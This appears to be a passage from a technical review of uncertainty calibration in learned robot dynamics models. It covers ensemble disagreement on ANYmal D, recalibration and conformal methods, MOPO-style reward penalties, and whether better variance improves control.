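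The *likelihood* is the only measure in the table that ranks the correct model first and heavily penalises the swapped one. However, it combines the accuracy of the mean and the quality of the variance in a single score, and its size depends on the units. Kégl and colleagues divide it by the likelihood of a fixed Gaussian that ignores the input, so a ratio of 1 means that the model predicts no better than that Gaussian. They found that a few test points with extremely low likelihood dominate the score when the test data differ from the training data, so they set a minimum likelihood and separately report how many points fall below it. The minimum is roughly the density of a standard Gaussian five standard deviations from its mean.

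Spearman's *rank correlation* sorts the transitions by predicted standard deviation and by actual error, then correlates the two sets of positions. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so the model whose standard deviations are five times too small gets the same correlation as the correct one. Even a perfect model doesn't reach a correlation of 1 on single errors, because chance affects each one. In the example, a cornering error is larger than a balancing error only 84% of the time.

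Predicted variances that only rank states correctly are enough for a planner that avoids the least predictable states, but estimating how often the robot will leave the track also requires variances of the right size. If a Wheelbot's planned path passes 3 cm from the edge and the true standard deviation is 5 cm instead of the predicted 1 cm, the robot will cross the edge once in four tries instead of once in 740.

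### The ANYmal D model: the claims and the test

Li and colleagues relied on both the ranking and the size of their robot model's uncertainty. They simulated trajectories of ANYmal D with the model and plotted the prediction error, the average predicted standard deviation and the disagreement among the model's five output heads over time. They wrote that the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", and used this to justify a reward penalty proportional to disagreement. The paper supports this with the plot but gives no correlation coefficient or coverage figure. A later version renames the model RWM-U and adds the claim that it propagates uncertainty effectively over long horizons.

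Singh tested these claims on the released model and data. The data consist of 10,000 rows recorded at 50 per second, or ten 20-second episodes. All twelve actions are exactly zero at the start of each episode. The simulator Isaac Lab sets actions to zero when it resets a robot, so the recordings probably come from a simulator rather than the physical ANYmal D. If so, Li and colleagues may be right that this environment has little randomness, although their loss would have driven the predicted variance towards zero however random the environment was.

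Singh took two separate 400-step trajectories from each episode, 20 in all. The model received 32 true steps of history and then predicted the other 368 from its own outputs. Consecutive steps and the 45 state variables are strongly related, so Singh treated each whole trajectory as one independent unit, and ten thousand rows count as at most 20 independent samples.

One step ahead, the standard deviation that each head predicts was on average 1,827 times smaller than the error. The disagreement did better, but it was also much too small:

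| Steps ahead | Outcomes within one standard deviation | Factor that would restore 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | – | 42 |

(The figures for 100 and 368 steps pool all the steps up to that point.)

The estimated size of the one-step shortfall depends on how it is measured. The mean error was 8.3 times the disagreement, and dividing by 0.80, the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian, gives a factor of 10.4. The mean squared error was 174 times what the disagreement implied, and the square root of that is 13.2. If every standard deviation were too small by the same factor and the errors were Gaussian, all three methods would agree, but they give 6.6, 10.4 and 13.2. The estimate is larger for methods that give large errors more weight, so some errors would still be extreme after rescaling every standard deviation by the same factor.

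The comparison is a somewhat harsh test of the disagreement, which is not meant to cover noise or model inadequacy. In principle the predicted variance should cover these, but here it was practically zero. The test shows that neither quantity, nor their sum, gives a usable interval.

### Why coverage fell with the horizon

The released code averages the five heads' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them. Every head therefore starts each step from the same state, and the disagreement after 100 steps measures only differences that arise in the last step.

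If five networks predict changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 per step and the code feeds back their average, the standard deviation between their predictions is 0.063 at every step. If each network instead continues from its own predictions, they reach 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 after ten steps, and the standard deviation is 0.63. The error of the average prediction also accumulates over the ten steps, so only the standard deviation from separate rollouts has a chance of tracking it.

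When Singh rolled the heads out separately, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between error and disagreement shrank by three quarters. Singh also trained new models and tested them on unseen episodes. With separate rollouts, ensembles that share layers reached 42% coverage and ensembles of three fully separate models reached 48%. Five fully separate models reached 60%, but this was measured on only four trajectories. Singh counted coverage from 58% to 78% as close enough to the target.

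This does not support the long-horizon claim for the released evaluation code. Singh did not test the rollouts that the release uses to train policies, which follow one head per simulated robot and might behave differently.

### What the disagreement gets right

Up to 100 steps ahead, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error over all state variables. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to grow along a rollout, so a count of the steps taken so far would also correlate with the error. Singh therefore compared the disagreement with the step count, and the disagreement ranked errors better at every horizon from 8 steps up.

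The size of the predicted state change was a stronger baseline, and it also needs no ensemble. On 70 shorter stretches, the disagreement's correlation with error at 100 steps was 0.28 higher than this baseline's. On the 20 full trajectories at 368 steps, the disagreement's advantage in ordinary linear correlation was smaller and inconclusive. When Singh held both the trajectory and the step number constant, the correlation between disagreement and error was still 0.42. The disagreement therefore contains information about where the model is wrong, although much less than the 0.90 suggests.

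RWM-U's first author told Singh that the code deliberately uses the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, where the paper's formula has the variance, and that the predicted variance is used only for analysis and does not affect the policy. The released code is also several revisions removed from the setup that trained the released model. The released evaluation gives the model the previous step's action instead of the current one, which raises the one-step error by 55%. Singh corrected the timing before measuring calibration, but had received no reply about the problem when Singh's paper was submitted. Li and colleagues never claimed that their intervals were calibrated. Adjusting the weight of the reward penalty could compensate for a constant error in the disagreement, but not for one that grows with the horizon.

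The evidence comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh trained no policy, so the paper does not show how the wrong scale would affect a controller. The released model may also have been trained on the ten episodes. If so, its coverage on new data would probably be lower than 4.6%, because in Singh's own models the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on unseen ones.

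### Measurements on other systems

Kégl and colleagues measured calibration on the simulated Acrobot, which has no noise. They trained on 5,000 transitions and tested on 20,000 others. These are the results for the version without angle jumps, on data from a simple controller:

| Model | Variance explained | KS, one step | Far-off outcomes | KS, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, constant variance | 67% | 0.046 | 0.11% | 0.127 |
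| Neural network, constant variance | 99.9% | 0.156 | 1.66% | 0.194 |
| Neural network, predicted variance | 99.9% | 0.080 | 0.12% | 0.089 |

The linear model has by far the least accurate mean but the best one-step calibration. Its errors are large everywhere, and a single standard deviation describes them fairly well on average. The system is deterministic, so this well-calibrated variance comes entirely from the model's misfit.

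The network with a constant variance has a KS of 0.156, about what you would get if the standard deviation were wrong by a factor of two. Predicting the variance halves the KS and removes most of the far-off outcomes, which suggests that the network's errors vary a lot between states. At ten steps the ordering changes, and the linear model is worse than the network with a predicted variance. The ten-step figures come from only 100 starting points and are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.03.

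Four studies compared a predicted uncertainty with outcomes or errors on control systems, and they tested different quantities:

| Study | System | Uncertainty tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | ANYmal D, probably simulated | Disagreement; each head's own variance | Both far too small |
| Kégl and colleagues | Simulated Acrobot, no noise | One network's variance | KS of 0.080 at one step |
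| Sharma and Precup | Simulated pendulum, noisy sensor | Variance and disagreement combined | About 68% within one standard deviation |
| *Terminal Matters* | Pushed objects, two real and two simulated | One network's variance | Error falls with more data; no coverage |

Only the pushing study measured calibration on a physical system, and it is the one study that doesn't report coverage. Brunzema and colleagues' unstable robot and Gibson and colleagues' off-road vehicle are also physical, but the results described earlier for them compare training methods. The good coverage on the pendulum doesn't show whether the predicted variance would have been right without the disagreement between ensemble members, and the pushing experiment provides no evidence about ensembles.

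The repeated pushes in *Terminal Matters* would be enough for a coverage test, which would count how many of the 1,000 outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation. Even if the ten repeats of each push counted as only one independent observation, the measured coverage would be accurate to about five percentage points.

### One scale factor or a map on probabilities

*Recalibration* adjusts a trained model's uncertainty on separate data. The simplest method multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one number $c$. On held-out transitions, divide each error by its predicted standard deviation to get $z_n=e_n/\sigma_n$. The likelihood is then highest when

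$$c^2=\frac1N\sum_n z_n^2 .$$

One could instead choose $c$ so that 68% of the $|z_n|$ are smaller than it, which gives the correct coverage at one standard deviation. For Gaussian errors, both methods give the same $c$. For errors with heavy tails, maximizing the likelihood gives a larger $c$, much as Singh's three estimates differed.

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a single factor to calibrate a probabilistic ensemble on simulated robots. After every episode they hold out a tenth of the data, train on the rest, and search between 0.01 and 100 for the factor that minimises the calibration error. They don't report the coverage before or after calibration.

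Their theory assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of the model's epistemic standard deviation at every state and action and in every episode at once. Fitting a factor on held-out data can't guarantee this, because it makes the uncertainty right only on average over those data. The model that predicted 0.29 everywhere needs only a small correction to reach 68% on average, but it would still be far too confident in corners.

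A more flexible method, which Singh traces to Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), learns a map between probabilities. It works in three steps:

1. For each held-out transition, compute $p_n=F_n(y_n)$, the probability that the model gave to an outcome no larger than the one that occurred.
2. Fit an increasing function $R$ that takes a stated probability $p$ to the fraction of the $p_n$ that are at most $p$. This is the calibration curve itself.
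3. For a new transition, replace the model's probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

If outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile 25% of the time, the map raises 10% to 25%. The method can correct errors in the shape of the predicted distribution that a scale factor cannot. For the cart with the unknown load, every outcome lies exactly one predicted standard deviation above or below the mean, so every $p_n$ is either 0.16 or 0.84. The fitted map therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0.16 and from 0.5 to 1 at 0.84. After the correction, the prediction for a 4 N push puts half of its probability on 0.2 m/s and half on 0.4 m/s. This matches the true distribution exactly, as do the corrected predictions for every other force.

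The map corrects predictions for one push at a time. A rollout that draws a new sample from the corrected distribution at every step still gives the cart a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s after ten pushes instead of 1.0. Because the method uses one map for all inputs, it can correct the cart's predictions only because the distribution of the cart's outcomes has the same shape for every force. With enough held-out data from the same distribution as the new transitions, the corrected probabilities match observed frequencies on average, but not necessarily in any particular state. In 2019, Malik and colleagues applied this kind of recalibration to a dynamics model used for reinforcement learning.

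Both recalibration methods only resize or reshape the uncertainty a model already predicts. They don't separate noise from model error, so a recalibrated model of a deterministic robot still predicts a spread as large as its errors.

### One factor per horizon

The factor needed in Singh's test grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so no single factor could be right for both. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each of six horizons on nine episodes and scored it on the tenth, with each of the ten episodes held out in turn.

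For the released model, coverage within one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons. Coverage within two standard deviations was only 84% at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because rescaling does not change the heavy tails. The CRPS, the score that Brunzema and colleagues use for training, improved from 0.66 to 0.58 at 100 steps.

The larger test on models that had never seen the test episodes held out every episode once. Coverage was close enough to the target in only 72 of 180 combinations of factor, test unit and horizon. Average coverage across all combinations at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly the target, so the factors were right on average but often wrong for a particular run. A factor fitted on one model also did not transfer to another, so the factors need refitting after every retraining.

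Multiplying the predicted standard deviation by a separate factor at each horizon would correct the width of the cart's predictions. After $T$ pushes, the true standard deviation is $0.1\,T$ and the rollout's is $0.1\sqrt T$, so the factor is $\sqrt T$. But this does not change the simulated trajectories. To compute the probability that the cart stays below a speed limit during all ten pushes, a planner must account for how the errors at different steps depend on each other, and ten separate widths do not contain that information.

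### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a region that contains the next state with at least a chosen probability, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the model is any good. The common version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model and fix it.
2. On $n$ new transitions, compute a score that measures how badly the model missed. For a Gaussian model a natural choice is $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$, the error term of the likelihood.
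3. To get 90% coverage, sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input, the region consists of all next states whose score would not exceed that threshold.

With 99 calibration transitions, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new transition is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that all 100 are equally likely to appear in any order, then its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. For $n$ calibration transitions with no tied scores, coverage is at least 90% and at most $1/(n+1)$ higher.

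The sample size in this argument is the number of exchangeable units, and consecutive steps of a robot are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before. Singh therefore counts whole episodes. With nine episodes, the guarantee only places coverage between 90% and 100%. With eight, the position in step 3 would be $0.9\times9=8.1$, rounded up to 9, which is more than the number of scores, so only the entire state space would have a 90% guarantee.

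The coverage guarantee holds on average over transitions, including the easy ones. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* cites a proof that finite data cannot guarantee 90% coverage for every state and action unless the prediction regions are useless. Its method, OCULAR, instead guarantees coverage for groups of similar inputs.

OCULAR uses a camera that measures depth and labels what is in view, so the robot can recognise a slippery floor before driving onto it. It converts each image into a map of the ground ahead, which a neural network compresses into six numbers. A decision tree then splits the data by velocity, action and these six numbers into groups with similar model errors. OCULAR computes a conformal threshold for each group on separate data, then multiplies the model's predicted covariance by a factor that depends on that threshold. Position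 is not an input, so the method can calibrate for places the robot has never visited, as long as they look like places in the data.

The paper motivates the method with cars on icy roads, but tests it on a simulated point that moves in a plane and accelerates on command. Its dynamics model is a fixed linear Gaussian, which is right on ordinary floor. On slippery patches, the true motion is amplified by a factor of 1.3. The target was 90% coverage. These are the results on one of four maps:

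| Method | Coverage, ordinary floor | Coverage, slippery floor | Region size, ordinary | Region size, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| One conformal threshold | 100.0% | 69.7% | 50 | 0.84 |
| One per group, using position | 91.4% | 93.4% | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| OCULAR | 90.6% | 93.4% | 1.00 | 1.11 |

A region size of 1 is the smallest volume that would contain 90% of outcomes if one could scale the model's covariance perfectly for each transition. The single threshold meets its guarantee on average, but on ordinary floor its regions have 50 times the necessary volume, which makes them about 2.7 times too wide in each of the state's four dimensions. On slippery floor they miss almost a third of the outcomes.

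OCULAR matched the method that uses position, even though its calibration data came only from the other three maps. Across all four maps, its coverage was between 90.5% and 93.8% on both kinds of floor. The larger regions on slippery floor mainly compensate for a wrong mean, so again this uncertainty should not be read as randomness. The guarantee covers only one step, and for longer plans the paper chains the scaled Gaussians together without claiming any coverage.

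| Method | What it can promise |
|---|---|
| One scale factor | Right coverage at one chosen level, on average over data like the held-out set |
| Map on probabilities | Right coverage at every level, on average over data like the held-out set |
| One factor per horizon | Right coverage at one level for each horizon, on average over similar runs |
| Split conformal | At least the chosen coverage on average, for a finite number of exchangeable units |
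| Local conformal | At least the chosen coverage on average within each group |

The first three guarantees are approximate and become accurate as the amount of held-out data grows. The two conformal guarantees hold exactly for any amount of data if the data are exchangeable.

### When the policy changes

All of these methods require new transitions to resemble the calibration data. A control system that learns breaks this condition by design, because engineers collect data with one policy, use the model to find a better policy, and then run that policy, which visits different states and takes different actions.

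If two thirds of the calibration transitions in the simulation are on ordinary floor, a single threshold that covers 100% of those and 70% of the transitions on slippery floor has the promised average coverage of 90%. If a new policy then takes a shortcut that puts the robot on slippery floor 90% of the time, coverage drops to 73%, although neither the model nor the robot has changed.

Per-group thresholds stay valid when only the frequency of the robot's visits to each group changes, because coverage holds separately within each group. They don't stay valid when the data within a group changes. For example, a decision tree fitted to the Wheelbot's slow early driving might put all speeds above 0.3 m/s in one group. That group's threshold would come only from speeds just above 0.3 m/s, but the final racing policy drives up to three times as fast.

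Model exploitation adds to the problem. The model can have larger errors in the states that the new policy steers toward than in other states equally similar to the old inputs, so comparing old and new inputs would not reveal this.

Curi and colleagues limit the problem by refitting their factor after every episode, so the calibration data are never more than one policy behind. A stricter approach is to run the new policy and recalibrate only on those runs, which are set aside for that purpose, but the robot has to make them before it has a valid interval. If whole runs are the exchangeable units, a 90% conformal region needs at least nine runs for each new policy.

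## Whether a better variance gives better control

Engineers want a predicted variance mainly because they expect robots to perform better with it, and reward is easier to measure than coverage. But reward is only an indirect test of the variance, because a planner uses the model to rank actions.

Suppose a planner has to stop a robot at a target, and the cost is the squared distance from it. The expected cost of a plan is the squared distance between the predicted mean and the target, plus the predicted variance. If plan A has a mean 3 cm from the target and a standard deviation of 1 cm, its expected cost is 10. If plan B has a mean 2 cm away and a standard deviation of 3 cm, its expected cost is 13, so the planner picks A. Doubling both standard deviations raises the costs to 13 and 40, and the planner still picks A. Halving them instead lowers the costs to 9.25 and 6.25, and the planner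 switches to B. If the model predicted the same variance for both plans, the variance would not affect the choice. A planner can therefore get full reward using a model whose variance is very wrong.

### The gain in simulators without noise

Chua and colleagues compared four types of model on a cart with a pole, a robot arm reaching, the same arm pushing an object, and the running robot HalfCheetah. Probabilistic ensembles earned the most reward on every task except the cart and pole. Single probabilistic networks came second, closely followed by ensembles of deterministic networks, and single deterministic networks came last. The paper gives the results as plots.

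All four tasks run in MuJoCo, where Tiwari and colleagues measured practically no randomness, so the variance output must have helped in some way other than by capturing randomness.

One possible cause is that a spread of simulated states makes the planner rely less on predictions far ahead. Chua and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the planner looked on HalfCheetah. With a deterministic model, performance was poor when the horizon was too long, because the planner relied on predictions that had become inaccurate. With a probabilistic model, the simulated states drift apart over time, and their average reward depends less and less on the later actions, so unpredictable later steps largely stop affecting the planner's choices. This happens whether the spread comes from noise or from model error.

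### Deterministic ensembles with a better loss

Lutter and colleagues found that the advantage of probabilistic ensembles over deterministic ones depends on how the deterministic ones are trained. They used five simulated systems from the DeepMind Control Suite: a cart with a pole, a finger that spins an object, a cup that catches a ball, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each system, they recorded 500 episodes at five stages of a policy's training, so the data range from random to optimal movements. They trained every model on the same recordings.

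The probabilistic ensembles earned more reward than deterministic ones trained on one-step squared error, as in PETS. Deterministic ensembles trained on squared error over several steps did as well as the probabilistic ones or better. They also did better when the planner replanned less often or when the task changed. Both types came close to the reward from planning with the simulator itself on every system except the humanoid, where both failed and the planner found actions that made the simulated body float in midair.

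The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because they used different amounts of data. PETS starts with very little data, when Chua and colleagues expect deterministic networks to overfit, and refits its model after every trial. Lutter and colleagues had about an hour of data even for the cart and pole. A variance output may still help early in learning.

They suggest two reasons why it can help in a system without noise. The first is that the noise from the lower variance limit makes errors in the model harder to exploit. Suppose a model of the ball and cup wrongly contains a 2 mm gap in the cup. Without noise, the planner can send the ball through the middle of the gap every time. With noise of 5 mm (one standard deviation), a ball aimed at the middle gets through only 16% of the time, so the plan scores much worse. In practice this noise was not always enough. The probabilistic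 ensembles solved the ball-and-cup task only after Lutter and colleagues also added noise to the inputs during training.

Their other reason is that a small network can predict a high variance in states it cannot fit and use its capacity elsewhere. The variance then reflects model error, as it did for the small networks of Abbas and colleagues. Lutter and colleagues also note that two earlier studies got the same performance with a variance fixed at one value for all states as with one that changes with the state.

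### Correcting a loss that shrinks the variance

More recent results also differ between tasks. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) compares probabilistic and deterministic models on four simulated dog tasks and three humanoid tasks. The probabilistic models did better on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues think the models' randomness makes it harder for the learning algorithm to exploit model errors. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best overall.

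Their models learn partly from a *value function* $V$, which estimates how much future reward a state will lead to. The loss compares the value of a sampled prediction $\hat s$ with the value of the recorded next state $s'$. Averaged over samples, it is

$$\mathbb E\big[(V(\hat s)-V(s'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[V(\hat s)]-V(s')\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat s)\big).$$

The last term penalises any spread in the predictions, just as the sampled squared error did in the robot model that Singh examined. Voelcker and colleagues remove it by drawing several samples, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. (They call the corrected loss "calibrated", which refers to where its minimum lies and not to coverage.)

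The correction clearly improved performance on the humanoid when the same loss also trained the value function, but made much less difference when the loss trained only the model. This suggests that a variance that is somewhat too small does little harm by itself. The full loss also includes a Gaussian likelihood, which probably kept the variance from collapsing in the uncorrected version, so the experiment does not compare a correct variance with no variance at all.

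Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead even in a noisy system. If a robot is equally likely to end up in a state worth 2 or a state worth 4, its expected value is 3. If the value changes continuously between the two states, some state in between is worth exactly 3, and a deterministic model can predict that state. The robot may never reach it, but a planner that only compares expected values will choose correctly.

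### Recalibrating the model and measuring reward

A more direct test is to change the model's uncertainty after training and see whether reward improves. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) did this with a PETS ensemble in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After every trial, they used held-out data to fit the map on probabilities described in the previous section for each state variable. The planner then sampled next states from the corrected distributions.

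The recalibrated ensemble did at least as well as the original on the three PETS tasks tested, which left out the reaching arm. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, where after about 180,000 steps it came close to the best reward of a strong model-free method, using about half the data the original needed. The curves average ten runs and show the best reward so far, so they would not show a later drop.

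This is good evidence that recalibration can improve control, but it doesn't separate the effect of the variance from that of the mean, because recalibrating the predicted probabilities can also move the centre of a prediction. If 70% of outcomes fall below the model's median, recalibration lowers the median. Malik and colleagues report that on the cart and pole, the corrected predictions were more accurate and had narrower intervals, especially in early trials, so part of the gain may come from a better mean. Multiplying every standard deviation by one factor would have been a cleaner test, since that doesn't change the mean.

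They also recalibrated a forecast of supermarket demand, which does vary unpredictably. A planner used the forecast to order 100 popular products in a simulation based on real sales. The cost was the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy:

| | Recalibrated | Original | Rule: order 1.5 times expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled units | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
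| Missing units | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total cost | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

Recalibration cut the cost by 18%. The paper's text gives 14%, which does not match its figures. Here too, the centre of the forecast may matter more than its width. If a product keeps for only one day, the order with the lowest expected cost is the median of demand, however wide the distribution. Stock mostly ran out under the original model, so recalibration probably corrected forecasts that were too low.

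Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model may still work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

### Predicted variance as a reward penalty

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. If the policy exploits an error in the model, no new data will correct it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

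$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,\max_i\big\lVert\sigma_i(s,a)\big\rVert .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma_i$ is the list of standard deviations that network $i$ of the ensemble predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations.

The penalty is motivated by a bound on how much the model can overstate a policy's reward. Replacing the real system with the model for one step changes the expected future reward by at most a constant times the distance between the two next-state distributions. Adding up these one-step limits over a trajectory gives the bound. If the penalty at every state and action is at least as large as the one-step limit there, the penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on the reward in the real system.

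This argument requires a measure of model error, but MOPO uses the predicted variance. The two differ in a noisy system. Suppose a model describes the Wheelbot on loose gravel perfectly. The distance between the predicted and true distributions is zero, so the theory requires no penalty there. But the predicted standard deviation is large, so MOPO would teach the robot to avoid gravel. This problem does not arise in a simulator without noise, because all of the predicted variance comes from model error or an artificial lower limit on the variance. Yu and colleagues say that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee and that they chose it because it works.

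They compared it with other penalties on two kinds of task. In the "mixed" tasks, the recordings come from a policy's own training on the same goal. In the other two, the goal is new: a robot recorded while running has to jump, and a four-legged robot recorded while running forward has to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average rewards:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker, mixed | Jumping | Running at an angle |
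|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | -981 | 19 |

On the new goals, where the policy has to leave the recorded data, learning without a penalty failed, and a penalty based on the predicted standard deviation did better than one based on disagreement between models. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, the average reward was the same with and without a penalty. On the jumping task, the predicted standard deviation did slightly better than the true model error, though the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. A more accurate error estimate therefore doesn't always give a better policy.

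These rewards reveal little about whether the predicted variance has the right size. Doubling every predicted standard deviation and halving $\lambda$ would leave the penalty unchanged, although the simulated next states would scatter more. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand, which compensates for any constant-factor error in the penalty.

### How well the penalties track model error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such penalties track the true error. They first tested models on recordings from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and picked the five whose reward the model overestimated most. They loaded the states and actions from these policies' simulated trajectories into MuJoCo, one step at a time, and compared the model's next state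 with the simulator's. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error on HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
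| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the predicted variance and the disagreement, tracked the error best. The predicted variance alone was almost as good as disagreement alone. Since the simulators have no noise, this is further evidence that the predicted variance measures error in them. On HalfCheetah, all three penalties were much less reliable on the policies that exploited the model, where a penalty matters most.

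The ensemble's standard deviation was also better at recognising large model errors than at recognising inputs far from the recorded data. It scored 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for the 10% of inputs farthest from the data, where guessing scores 0.5. A policy can sometimes leave the data without a high penalty, but the model may still be accurate there.

Lu and colleagues then trained policies with the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and automatic adjustment of $\lambda$. With one setting for all tasks, the average score was 49.0 (a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100), 43% above MOPO tuned separately for each task. Because three things changed at once, the better penalty may account for only part of the gain. They also searched for the best settings on each of twelve datasets. The selected penalty was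 the ensemble's standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's penalty on three, and never disagreement alone.

They point out that offline work with learned models had so far used only deterministic environments. None of these results shows whether a variance penalty helps when the variance comes from real noise. For a real robot, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to a different learning algorithm, PPO, and penalises only epistemic uncertainty. This avoids penalising the robot for ordinary noise, but it also discards the information that the variance gives about poorly fitted states.

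Uncertainty can also be used as a hard limit instead of a penalty. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter that changes a robot's action if it would lead to a failure or to a state where Infoprop's entropy is too high. On a simulated cart and pole and a simulated walker, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods. The limit responds mainly to disagreement between networks, so the result is weak evidence on whether a better predicted variance improves control.

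### Likelihood and reward

Using maximum-likelihood training for control rests on the assumption that a model with a higher likelihood will also control better. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using the PETS method with 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 models of HalfCheetah. They compared each model's one-step likelihood with its average reward over ten trials. On data from expert trajectories, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. On data that covered the whole state space, there was no clear trend.

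Two dynamics models with similar likelihoods can give very different control. In one experiment, researchers started from a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except at one moment. Because the researchers searched for such a model deliberately, the result shows that these models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

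The likelihood is an average over the dataset, so rare transitions have little influence on it. Suppose 1% of transitions involve contact, and one model predicts a variance ten times too large on those transitions and the correct variance elsewhere. By the formula for the excess loss, $1/k+\ln k-1$, its average loss in each dimension is 0.014 above the minimum. A second model, whose standard deviation is 10% too large everywhere, is 0.017 above the minimum. The first model has the better likelihood, but a planner that has to push an object would do much better with the second.

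On the cart and pole, probabilistic models reached a high reward and then got worse as training continued, even though their loss on held-out data was still improving. Deterministic models never reached full performance. The planner was "expectation-based", which in PETS means that it feeds only the predicted mean back into the model. If the term means the same here, the variance output could have helped only by changing how the mean was trained.

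As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave transitions near the best trajectory more weight in the loss. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Lutter and colleagues found a similar mismatch for squared error. In the ball-and-cup task, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their error was ten times that of models with finer steps. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes how best to train the model as an open question.

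### Real robots

Real robots have noise, so a variance that matches it could be more useful on them than in MuJoCo. In 2019, Lambert, Drew and colleagues used a probabilistic network to learn low-level control of a quadrotor. A later example is the Mini Wheelbot's racing policy, which was trained on 11 minutes of driving. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain what the variance does in that policy.

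The ensemble replaces the physics simulator, and MuJoCo only renders the images. Infoprop removes the disagreement between networks from the simulated motion, so the remaining noise comes from the predicted variance.

Frauenknecht and colleagues compare this noise to *domain randomisation*. Engineers who train a policy in a hand-built simulator usually vary its physical parameters at random, so that the policy still works on a real robot that differs from the simulator. Choosing how much to vary them is tedious, because the policy fails on the robot if they vary too little and becomes overly cautious if they vary too much. The learned model instead learns the amount of randomness from the recorded data.

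The comparison with domain randomisation isn't exact, because Infoprop draws new noise at every step. Its training covers recovery from many small, independent disturbances, but not a whole lap on a floor that is slipperier than average. A simulator with one random friction value per run would cover that.

The Wheelbot clearly outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller, but that comparison doesn't show how much the variance contributed, because the two controllers also differ in their dynamics model and in how they choose actions. A cleaner experiment would train three policies inside the same ensemble: one with the learned variance, one with no noise and one with twice the standard deviation. The training would run in simulation, so the robot would only have to drive the laps. If the policy with no noise raced as well as the others, the variance would not be needed for this task.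 If the policy with doubled noise drove the best laps, that would show that extra disturbances make a policy more robust, but not that the robot is twice as noisy as the model predicts.
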